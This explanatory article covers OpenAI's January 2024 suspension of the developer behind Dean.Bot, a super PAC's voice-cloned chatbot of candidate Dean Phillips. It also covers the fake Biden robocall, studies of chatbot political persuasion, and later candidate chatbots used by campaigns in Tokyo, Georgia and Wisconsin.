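# OpenAI's January 2024 ban of Dean.Bot, the chatbot that imitated candidate Dean Phillips

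## What Dean.Bot was, who paid for it and how OpenAI stopped it

Dean.Bot was a voice chatbot that answered questions as Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who challenged President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination in 2024. We Deserve Better, a group that supported Phillips, put it online in the week before the New Hampshire primary of 23 January 2024. The bot used a model from OpenAI, whose usage policies barred political campaigning and impersonating candidates. Late on Friday 19 January, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, the start-up that had built the bot, and Delphi took it offline that night. Spectrum News reported that this was the first known time OpenAI had restricted the use of AI in a political campaign.

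Phillips had entered the race late, in October 2023, as a long shot. According to *Pass the Torch USA* (2024), a FactCheck.org profile of another pro-Phillips group, he first tried to persuade better-known Democrats to run, citing early polls that suggested Biden could lose to Donald Trump. New Hampshire was the obvious place to challenge Biden. It held its Democratic primary, the state's vote on whom the party should nominate, earlier than the national party wanted, so Biden stayed off the ballot and his supporters had to write in his name.

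Phillips's campaign was short of money. Allison (2024) reported in *America's billionaire investors are lining up behind their favorite candidates for 2024* that it took in $5 million in the last quarter of 2023 and had $360,000 in cash at the end of the year. The largest source was Phillips, who lent the campaign $4 million. Biden and the Democratic National Committee started 2024 with $117 million.

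A super PAC can fill part of such a gap. It is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums to support a candidate but may not coordinate that spending with the candidate. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2024), an ordinary political committee may accept no more than $5,000 a year from a donor and nothing from companies or unions, while a super PAC may accept any amount from all of them as long as it stays independent. We Deserve Better was a super PAC, and Dean.Bot was one of its projects.

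### How the bot worked

Visitors to the Dean.Bot website first had to accept a disclaimer that the speaker was an AI and not the real Phillips. They could then ask questions, and the bot answered in real time in an imitation of his voice.

Dean.Bot spoke through a voice clone, synthetic speech made by software that had learned from recordings of Phillips. The content of its answers drew on about 236,000 words from podcasts, interviews and speeches. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, composed each answer on the spot, and the voice clone read it aloud. Delphi reached OpenAI's model through the API, the paid connection that lets outside developers build products on a company's AI model, so voters talked to the bot without opening ChatGPT.

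The source material therefore guided the bot's answers but did not restrict them. A language model drawing on 236,000 words of a politician's talk will usually give answers close to the politician's views, but it can also produce statements the politician never made, on subjects the politician never discussed. The makers acknowledged this in their disclaimer, which The New Republic's *The A.I. Bot Version of Dean Phillips Is Way Better* reproduced in full. They called the bot "a fun educational tool", admitted that it might "say things that are wrong, incorrect, or shouldn't be said", and advised users to take the answers with a grain of salt. They also told users plainly that they would be speaking to an AI voice bot of the congressman. But they referred to themselves only as "we", so a reader could not learn from the disclaimer that a super PAC was behind the project.

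The New Republic's writer also tried the bot. It said that every baby is a blessing when asked about constituents' babies, and that shared meals bring people together when asked about deep-fried Twinkies. When the writer claimed to like it better than the real Phillips, it answered politely and reminded the writer that it was not the actual Dean Phillips, so the disclosure was not limited to the opening screen, at least in that conversation.

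The most telling exchange was about diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. That week Phillips's campaign removed the phrase from a heading on its website, at about the time that a large donor who opposed such programmes was sending the super PAC money. Asked whether the programmes do more harm than good, the bot said that "the benefits outweigh the potential drawbacks when done right." When the New York Times had asked Phillips much the same question, he declared support for diversity, for equity and for inclusion, and complained about the media's interest in slogans. Voters who called the bot that week could therefore get a firmer answer than Phillips was willing to give. The New Republic's writer joked that the bot was more independent-minded than the man, but it seems more likely that the bot's material predated the change to the website.

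### Delphi and its earlier candidate clones

Delphi made AI copies of people under the tagline "clone yourself". Its co-founder Dara Ladjevardian had already applied the idea to the 2024 presidential election. *Chat2024* (Schreckinger, 2023) describes a Delphi site of the same name, which went live in September 2023 with chatbots of 17 leading candidates. Users could question one chatbot, put the same question to all 17, or have two debate each other. Each chatbot drew on at least a hundred sources, such as video appearances and writings, and a voice feature could read the replies aloud.

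The imitations were decent but sometimes wrong. The Cornel West bot had West's flowery manner. The Robert F. Kennedy Jr. bot gave answers supporting social media platforms' right to refuse to publish content, although the real Kennedy had asked Congress that June to stop platforms from censoring.

Ladjevardian traced the project to his mother's losing 2020 race for Congress in Houston as the Democratic candidate. While knocking on doors for her, he found that most voters knew the candidates only from snippets of television, and he thought a chatbot could tell them more. He also planned to have campaigns pay to host clones on their own websites, and Delphi would offer to analyze voters' questions for them. Dean.Bot was close to the product he had described four months earlier, except that the customer was a super PAC rather than a campaign.

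Chat2024 ran partly on OpenAI's technology. Ladjevardian told Schreckinger that its bots used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (a company that hosts freely downloadable models) for separate jobs such as working out the intent of a question, supplying context and reasoning. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not object, which matters for judging Delphi's later claims about its own state of mind. However, Chat2024 was a showcase that covered rivals side by side, whereas a group trying to get Phillips elected had ordered Dean.Bot. A rule against campaigning therefore fits Dean.Bot much better than Chat2024, though a rule against chatbots that pretend to be candidates fits both.

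In 2023, a super PAC backing Francis Suarez, then the mayor of Miami and briefly a Republican candidate, launched an AI Suarez to take voters' questions. Dean.Bot was therefore not the first candidate chatbot, if the term means a program that answers voters' questions in the first person as a candidate or on a candidate's behalf, although GZERO Media's *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* treated it as the first stand-in for a candidate in the 2024 race. The intervention by the model's maker, OpenAI, in January 2024 was new.

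### We Deserve Better and its money

Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, started the super PAC. Krisiloff had been chief of staff to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and by then ran Conception, a company trying to turn stem cells into human eggs. His brother Scott, an executive at the fusion company Helion Energy, sat on the super PAC's board until 5 January 2024. Meryl Kornfield and Elizabeth Dwoskin broke the story of the bot in The Washington Post, which traced the effort to an introduction by Andrew Yang, who had sought the 2020 Democratic nomination and endorsed Phillips in this race.

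The committee registered on 1 December 2023. A week later, Political Wire's *Silicon Valley Makes Its Anti-Biden Move* (2023) relayed a report in the newsletter Puck that the committee had raised half a million dollars. According to the Post, the launch money came from 17 donors, including Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Neal Khosla, who runs a health start-up. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman then promised $1 million, which he said he would wire on 16 January, and called Phillips an "asymmetric investment". By mid-January, press reports put the total at $4 million or more.

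Official figures are consistent with that. The Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) lists $5,230,657 received and $5,060,887 spent by the committee through the end of 2024. Of the amount spent, $2,905,066 went on independent expenditures, the legal term for money spent urging a vote for or against a candidate without that candidate's involvement.

That last number is lower than one circulating at the time. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, counted over $3.3 million in independent expenditures by late January 2024, and ProPublica's *We Deserve Better, Inc. Independent Expenditures* (2024) at one point showed $3,466,728 in support of Phillips. Double counting probably explains the gap. On 17 January the super PAC reported two broadcast purchases for New Hampshire, of $316,173 and $49,248, and one for Massachusetts of $365,421, exactly their sum. Two days later it reported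 $137,671 for each state. Boston stations reach New Hampshire viewers, so the super PAC seems to have listed the same advertisements once for each state in the rapid reports that committees must file before an election.

The price of the bot is harder to find. ProPublica's entries from 22 December to 20 February name Google, Meta, television stations, a printer and advertising firms, but not Delphi. The committee also spent more than $2 million on things other than independent expenditures, which could include a payment to Delphi. Either way, the super PAC was mainly an advertising operation, and the bot was a sideline.

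Altman was asked to fund the project and declined, as The New Republic also reported, though some coverage described him as a backer. Reporters also called the committee "tied to Sam Altman", which was fair because Krisiloff, who ran the project, had worked with Altman in his old job.

The super PAC's independence from Phillips was also challenged. On 29 January 2024 Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, that the Krisiloff brothers had advised the Phillips campaign until ten days before they registered the committee. Citing Rolling Stone, it alleged that they had belonged to the campaign's leadership chat group, run at least a dozen focus groups and commented on a polling memo in which "We Deserve Better" was a possible slogan. McCoy (2024), the committee's lawyer, replied that the brothers had briefly volunteered their technology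 expertise and had used no private campaign information afterwards.

The Federal Election Commission dismissed the case by four votes to none (*MUR #8206*). Its published analysis, which Peña-Wallace (2025) sent to the committee, found no sign that the campaign had shared plans that shaped the one advertisement at issue, a television spot about health care. The case did not involve Dean.Bot, so the dismissal does not settle how the coordination rules would apply to a chatbot that speaks as the candidate.

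### From OpenAI's post to the takedown

On Monday 15 January OpenAI (2024) published a post on its approach to that year's elections worldwide. Dean.Bot closely matched what two of its rules prohibited. OpenAI did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying, at least until it knew more about how persuasive its tools could be. It also did not allow chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates.

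Dean.Bot went public that same week. The Post's reporters asked about OpenAI's prohibitions while preparing their story, which ran on Thursday 18 January. Krisiloff told the paper that day that he had since asked Delphi to remove ChatGPT from the bot and use open-source models instead. The people involved used "open-source" to mean models that anyone can download and run without the maker's permission, so OpenAI's rules could not apply to a bot built entirely on them.

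OpenAI acted late on Friday, which the Post said was in response to its article, and Delphi then disabled the bot. The Post reported the suspension on Saturday. On Sunday Delphi wrote on X that it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's terms allowed a political action committee supporting Phillips to create a clone of him, and that it had apologised to both OpenAI and We Deserve Better. Delphi had been courting campaigns since September, but it had now changed its own terms to bar political organisations and individuals from its platform. On Monday 22 January, the day before the vote, visitors to the site found a notice of technical difficulties and the line "DeanBot is away campaigning right now!"

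It is unknown which model ran the bot in its last hours, and neither OpenAI nor Delphi has named it. Spectrum News reported Krisiloff as saying that a "new bot" stayed up until late Friday, which suggests that Delphi had switched to an open-source model. Delphi could have switched quickly because it already worked with models from several suppliers. But if the bot ran entirely on an open-source model by then, losing access to OpenAI would not have stopped it, and Delphi must have taken it down for other reasons, perhaps to mend relations with a supplier it needed for the rest of its business. If the bot still relied partly on OpenAI, the suspension would have broken it.

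The two companies also disagreed about intent. In a statement to Spectrum News and Reuters, OpenAI accused the developer of "knowingly violating" its API policies, which it summarized as a ban on political campaigning and on imitating a person "without consent". Delphi called it an error. OpenAI offered no evidence for "knowingly", and Delphi's account has some support, since the company had openly run 17 candidate clones partly on OpenAI's models for four months without any known complaint. Its account is weaker for the end of the week, because OpenAI had restated its rules on Monday and Krisiloff knew of the problem and had raised it with Delphi by Thursday at the latest. If OpenAI's model was still answering voters on Friday, "knowingly" was a fair word for that last day or so, whatever Delphi had believed at the launch.

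The post of 15 January ruled out all chatbots that pretend to be real people, without the qualification "without consent". It never became clear whether Phillips had agreed to the bot. His campaign did not answer Spectrum News, and a super PAC that sought a candidate's approval would have risked breaking the ban on coordination.

*OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024), on the trade site Voicebot.ai, wrongly described Dean.Bot as a custom GPT that Delphi had to withdraw from the GPT Store. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor and share inside ChatGPT, and the GPT Store is OpenAI's catalogue of them. Dean.Bot had its own web address and spoke in a cloned voice, and OpenAI cited its API policies and the removal of a developer account. All of this points to an outside product built on the API. The difference matters in practice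 because suspending a developer's account cuts off everything the developer runs on OpenAI's models, while removing a GPT from the store takes down only that bot.

Biden won the primary on 23 January as a write-in candidate, with about 64 percent of the vote. Phillips, whose name was on the ballot, came second with about 20 percent. He withdrew on 6 March and endorsed Biden.

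## The case for barring chatbots that speak as candidates

OpenAI gave a separate reason for each of the two rules that Dean.Bot broke. It said it banned campaign applications because it was still working out how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion", meaning arguments fitted to the individual user. That reason covers anything a campaign might build on OpenAI's models, including a program that drafts fundraising emails or a chatbot that argues for a candidate under its own name. It is also provisional, because the concern could go away as OpenAI learns more.

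OpenAI banned impersonation because people want to know and trust that they are dealing with a real person, business or government. That reason doesn't apply to campaign tools that impersonate no one. It does apply outside campaigns, so a bot posing as a town council breaks the rule just as a bot posing as a candidate does. Dean.Bot broke the rules against both impersonation and campaigning, because it spoke as Phillips and campaigned for him. If the super PAC had ordered a chatbot that discussed Phillips in the third person, it would have avoided impersonation but still broken the rule on campaigning.

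The concern about identity applies to Dean.Bot less well than the rule itself does, because the disclaimer let users know they were not talking to the real Phillips. Anyone who wants to bar a disclosed imitation therefore has to show that it does harm even when it doesn't deceive its users.

### Why a disclaimer may not be enough

Paul Barrett, deputy director of the Stern Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University, made such an argument in the week of the launch. He told The Washington Post, in *Silicon Valley insiders are trying to unseat Biden with help from AI*, that he saw "a Pandora's box problem". Once AI versions of candidates are chatting with voters, he argued, it is a short step to opponents' bots that fool voters about what a politician has said. He said people would soon become so cynical about fake communication that nobody would believe anything, presumably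 including what real candidates say. A disclaimer on Dean.Bot does not prevent this, because it protects only the people who use Dean.Bot, and Barrett feared later harm to other voters.

The weak point in the argument is that Barrett did not explain why honest bots would make deceptive ones more likely or more effective. Perhaps voters who get used to chatting with a candidate's clone will stop checking who made it. But someone who has talked to Dean.Bot has also learned that a computer can copy Phillips's voice, and might be more suspicious of the next call. That suspicion would make deception harder, but it would also cause the general distrust that Barrett predicted, because suspicious voters would doubt genuine calls too.

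The argument from accuracy applies regardless of what other people build later. A campaign can check a leaflet before printing it, and the candidate can answer for every sentence, but nobody could check Dean.Bot's improvised answers in advance. The Post contrasted Dean.Bot with earlier candidate bots, such as those for Francis Suarez and the Republican Asa Hutchinson, which appeared to use scripted replies. An improvised answer can commit a candidate, in the first person and in his own voice, to something he never said, as Dean.Bot's answer about diversity programmes and the Kennedy bot's answer about social media had shown. The problem is worse when a super PAC runs the bot, because it can hardly ask the candidate to review the answers.

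The disclaimer warned voters that answers could be wrong but not which ones, and voters may not have been able to tell for themselves. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated AI-written answers in public figures' names against the answers those people had given in debates. Participants judged the imitations more authentic, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they compared the two directly. The imitations' lead in coherence was larger, at 1.25 standard deviations for single answers, so participants may partly have preferred tidy prose to transcribed speech. Even so, sounding like the candidate is poor evidence that an answer reflects the candidate's views.

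### How far chatbots move voters

OpenAI was worried about persuasion but admitted it knew little about it, and researchers have since filled much of that gap. Two large studies were published on 4 December 2025, in Nature and Science.

In their Nature study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it over about six minutes and rated their support for the candidates before and after.

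Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the resulting shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. They noted that political advertising probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, although a vote is harder to change than a rating. People who had opposed the bot's candidate moved most, but accounts conflict on which side moved further. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters 2.3 points towards Harris, while Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that it was Trump voters who moved 3.9 points. Few participants moved far enough to change how they planned to vote.

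The effects were larger where opinions were presumably less fixed. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the team ran the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and a bot arguing for the candidate a participant favoured less moved participants about 10 points towards that candidate. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. A primary with a little-known challenger such as Phillips probably resembles these cases more than it does the race between Trump and Harris.

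In the 2025 *Science* study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 percentage points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

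The team also tested personalized persuasion, which OpenAI had singled out. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. Telling them to supply facts and evidence helped far more, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. OpenAI was therefore right to worry about persuasion, but it was probably wrong to focus on personalization.

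Those claims were not always accurate. The study's automated checker, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinion by 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that a bot needing ever more facts eventually runs out of good ones. In the Nature study most claims were accurate, but bots for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. These findings strengthen the accuracy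 argument against candidate chatbots, because a campaign that tunes its bot to persuade people will probably get one that misstates more facts and presents those errors as the candidate's own words.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether chatbots can change what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 people, chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A candidate's chatbot is likely to attract sympathisers, so it may do more to get supporters to act than to convert opponents, and a study of opinions alone would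 miss that effect. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and the researchers doubted that unpaid voters would give a bot the same attention.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with skilled people. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for hours, shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from writing more text in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. A voice bot like Dean.Bot has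 to speak at roughly a human caller's pace, so it would probably lose some of this advantage.

None of the chatbots in these experiments posed as a candidate. In the Nature study they argued for Trump, Harris and their Canadian and Polish counterparts, and participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them. Most later studies did not involve candidates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, had four leading models argue about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The conversations were also in text, so they provide little evidence of how much a familiar voice persuades people.

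A bot that speaks as the candidate could be more persuasive if voters warm to what feels like a personal conversation. It could also be less persuasive, because it could hardly look neutral, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) also reports a penalty for using AI to contact voters. On present evidence, OpenAI's concern about persuasion supports limits on campaign chatbots in general, but not stricter limits on bots that speak as the candidate than on bots that argue for the candidate.

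### The fake Biden call

Two days after OpenAI suspended Delphi, a voice clone did deceive New Hampshire voters. On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call that imitated Biden's voice. The voice told them to save their vote for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Trump. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging voters to write in Biden's name.

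Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant, had commissioned the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, reconstructed the scheme from his emails and interviews. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer sent a script to a street magician at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The magician made them for $150 with software from the voice company ElevenLabs. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls.

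According to Fortune (2024), Kramer had a contract with the Phillips campaign to get the candidate on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, but he said that he had acted alone and that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. Phillips denied any knowledge of the scheme and disavowed the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (NHPR, 2024). There is no known link between the calls and We Deserve Better or Delphi.

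Kramer said he had meant the call as a warning about AI, but his behaviour at the time is hard to reconcile with that. He sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", told him that nobody could trace them, and admitted his part only after the magician went public a month later.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using false caller ID, although it had confirmed that February that its restrictions on calls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated ones. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the scheme, agreed to pay $1 million; WBUR (2024) reported that the FCC had first sought $2 million. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He had admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political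 operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Supporters of supplier bans can fairly cite that verdict as a reason not to leave impersonation to the criminal courts.

The call is good evidence that the fear of voice clones is justified. It took a little over an hour to make and cost less than many people's phone bill. At least one recipient believed it. She rang the number on her caller ID and said President Biden had called her.

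Kramer's robocall is much weaker evidence for Barrett's claim that disclosed bots lead to deceptive ones. The message was a fixed recording that could not converse, and it relied on voters' trust in ordinary phone calls, which long predates candidate chatbots. Kramer ordered the calls on Friday 19 January, a day after the Post's story on Dean.Bot, so he could have known about the bot, but his plan did not depend on it and barring it would not have stopped him. OpenAI's January post also contained a separate rule against applications that discourage people from voting. Had Kramer used OpenAI's tools, that rule would have covered his call without restricting a labelled chatbot like Dean.Bot.

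Barrett was predicting a gradual change, so one call in the same week cannot refute him. News coverage may have given some early support to his fear of general distrust. On Monday 22 January, Spectrum News reported the suspension of Dean.Bot and the investigation of the Biden call in a single article, so its readers learned of a labelled imitation and a fraudulent one together.

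## The case for allowing candidate chatbots that disclose what they are

On the day The Washington Post first reported on Dean.Bot, Phillips spoke at an AI event in New Hampshire. *Silicon Valley insiders are trying to unseat Biden with help from AI* reported that he favoured campaigns and PACs using AI, with guardrails, and said the country should already have AI regulations for political campaigns. He also expected that showing people good uses of AI would lead them to celebrate it instead of fearing it. The rules Phillips wanted could allow a labelled chatbot, which OpenAI's refusal to serve campaigns ruled out.

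The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns' fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) reported a Georgia poll in which two-thirds of Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. These results show little of the enthusiasm Phillips predicted, but they are a poor test of his idea because Georgia's campaigns had already shown voters plenty of bad uses of AI, including a fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had seen a farm only on Instagram.

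The makers of Dean.Bot hoped that it would make Phillips accessible to more voters. The bot's website could take calls all day, so it could reach voters whom a candidate would not have time to meet before a primary. *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* quotes the website's description of a future in which, within five years, anyone could talk to the president through AI and the president would learn from the combined feedback. The makers also hoped the bot would start a discussion about how to regulate such tools.

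Delphi's co-founder Dara Ladjevardian had found as a canvasser that voters knew little about the candidates, and he argued that a chatbot could answer each voter's own questions. He had a commercial interest in the argument, and it applies better to Chat2024, which included many rival candidates, than to a bot built for one of them. Still, campaigns have always informed voters in order to persuade them, and a voter who asks Dean.Bot about health care may learn something that a 30-second advertisement leaves out.

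The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a more developed case in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025). They recalled that Barack Obama's 2008 campaign promised voters a two-way relationship through social media, and they thought no American candidate had yet used AI to keep that promise on a large scale. They dismissed most early uses as stunts or attempts to get more out of fundraising emails. They were more interested in the chance for a politician to hear from huge numbers of voters and change the platform in response.

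*AI and the Future of American Politics*, an October 2025 essay in Schneier on Security, expects AI to matter most to challengers of incumbents in safe seats, who get both a useful tool and a way to attract news coverage. Its example is Jason Palmer, another little-known Democrat, who beat Biden in the American Samoa primary after making heavy use of AI avatars. The essay still favors limits on what campaigns can do, and it complains that AI in politics has few rules and no safeguards.

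### Candidate chatbots in use

Schneier and Sanders found the closest example of their ideal in Tokyo, where Takahiro Anno, a software engineer in his thirties, ran for governor as an independent in 2024. His campaign put an AI avatar of him on YouTube. The avatar drew on his manifesto and answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day continuous livestream. Older voters could instead phone a clone of his voice, according to a speech transcribed on SayIt.

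Anno's developers tried to address the worry about improvised replies. According to blu3mo's *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, a summary of a video in which three of them explain the system, the software searched its material for relevant passages, filtered them, had a language model write an answer, and then checked that answer for invented claims. The summary gives no error rate, so it is unclear how well the check worked. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4, so AI Anno appears to have broken OpenAI's rule against campaigning. This was only a few months after OpenAI had suspended Delphi, yet AI Anno ran for the whole campaign. It did not impersonate Anno without his consent, because his own campaign ran it.

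Anno came fifth out of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes, and in 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. Nobody knows how much the avatar contributed to either result. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) also shows that the avatar was only part of his method. Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and invited the public to edit it. He accepted 87 changes in 2024. One user proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and saw the proposal in the platform a day later. The avatar mainly explained Anno's policies to voters, who could change them through GitHub. Dean.Bot explained policies but gave voters no such way to change them, so the Tokyo example supports it less than it first seems to.

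The closest American successor to Dean.Bot is the similarly named "Dean Machine." Clark Dean, a businessman and long-shot candidate in the 2026 Republican primary for governor of Georgia, launched it on his campaign website that April. It answers typed questions in the first person. The campaign ran it, so the candidate's consent was not in doubt. In its press release, *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches "Dean Machine"* (2026), the campaign promised clear notices that the speaker was an AI, answers in several languages and no login. It also said that Dean and his team would review what voters asked.

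The Atlanta Journal-Constitution tried the Dean Machine. Told to be honest about Dean's low poll numbers, the bot replied, "If I lose having made that case honestly, I can live with that." The answer is harmless, but it is a program's description of the candidate's feelings, written on his behalf. The newspaper pointed out that a bad reply on abortion could go viral and damage the campaign. That risk gives a candidate who runs his own bot a strong reason to test it and correct it quickly. An outside group would suffer much less from a bad reply, which is a good argument for treating campaign bots more leniently than super PAC bots. It is not publicly known how many Georgians used the Dean Machine, and there is no evidence that it won Dean votes.

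Convos, a start-up, builds political chatbots that text voters first and then answer their replies, using the candidate's biography, policies and event details supplied by a client. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the outside group Defend Our Courts used it to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 responded. The bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and discussed Taylor in the third person, so it did not impersonate her. Nothing suggests that Taylor approved it. Her campaign said only that it could not control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently.

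Taylor won easily, so any effect of the texts can't be seen in the result. The response rate of about one in a hundred is low for something its makers describe as a conversation with voters, but 10,000 exchanges in under three weeks is far more than a candidate could manage in person. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News that the service was "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who had received a text could write back with a question at any time. Campaigns also get a report of the most common questions and frustrations.

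Carroll said Convos differs from ChatGPT because it relies solely on the client's data. That restriction should keep its answers closer to the candidate's positions than those of a bot without it. The answers could still be false, because the client chooses the data and a system that replies to open questions in any language presumably still generates its own sentences.

Other campaigns have tried the same approach. Carroll told NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100 for 2026. A competitor, Vector Political, reported that 5 to 10 percent of people respond to its texts. It has sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which suggests that many of those responses go no further. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress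 in West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel that his campaign was listening.

### Whether Phillips needed a chatbot

Colin Delany, who has written about digital politics for decades, thought Dean.Bot solved the wrong problem. In *Don't Mock that Dean Phillips AI Chatbot. Learn From It*, published in Campaigns & Elections, he accepted that a talking candidate bot could be useful to people with impaired vision, and that some voters might feel closer to a candidate after a virtual conversation. But anyone curious about Phillips's positions could read most of them on his website. Phillips first needed to get people's attention, and a bot they had to visit a web page to use didn't help him do that.

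Delany considered the reply that the bot was itself a bid for attention, since reporters like to cover new AI tools. It did get Phillips into the news, but within days the headlines were about the ban. Delany called the project an own goal that a few seconds of searching for OpenAI's rules would have prevented.

This criticizes the super PAC's judgment but gives no reason to forbid such bots, because a campaign is free to waste its money. It does weaken the claim about accessibility. A candidate bot can help a voter who already wants to ask something, and an obscure candidate has few such voters. Convos partly gets around this by texting people first, but that adds to the messages that many of them already resent. The publicity value is also likely to shrink. Schneier and Sanders noted that several campaign bots in the 2024 cycle got attention for being the first of their kind, and expected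 voters in 2026 to be harder to impress.

### What a label does for voters

Everyone who defends these bots relies on disclosure. Disclosure can help voters in at least two ways, by telling them that they are not talking to the candidate and by putting them on guard against persuasion, but the evidence for the second is weak. Participants in the Nature experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their ratings of the candidates. Because all of them knew, the experiments cannot show whether the warning reduced the shift, but they do show that disclosure doesn't eliminate the risk of persuasion.

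Labels may also make voters trust campaigns somewhat less, since *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* reports a penalty for AI outreach. This penalty is a problem for campaigns but not obviously bad for voters, who may have good reason to discount what a campaign's chatbot tells them. It also gives campaigns a motive not to disclose their use of AI. Vendors told NPR that their clients were reluctant to go public, partly because they did not know how voters would react.

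Convos says its experience has been better. Its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections, in *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting with an AI. He called this anecdotal, and the people who keep chatting with a labelled bot are those who do not mind one. Convos also encouraged its clients to disclose but did not require it. Voluntary labels are a weak basis for allowing candidate chatbots, because the campaigns with most to gain from hiding the AI can leave them off. North Dakota and California instead require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

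Josh Justice, who runs a conventional political texting company, raised a different objection. He told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting a lot better but defeats the original purpose of such texts, which was contact between people. His company competes with the AI firms, but he has a point, since a voter who knows that Dean.Bot is a chatbot still hasn't met Phillips.

### Consent and the coordination rules

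OpenAI's objection to impersonation "without consent" seems to leave room for a bot that has the candidate's permission. For a super PAC, however, claiming permission may create another problem. As Voicebot.ai observed, We Deserve Better could either admit that it had built the bot without Phillips's permission or imply that he had worked with a group that must stay independent of him.

Whether Phillips consented remains unknown. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that We Deserve Better declined to add to what Krisiloff had told the Post. Phillips's general support for PACs using AI is far from permission to clone his voice.

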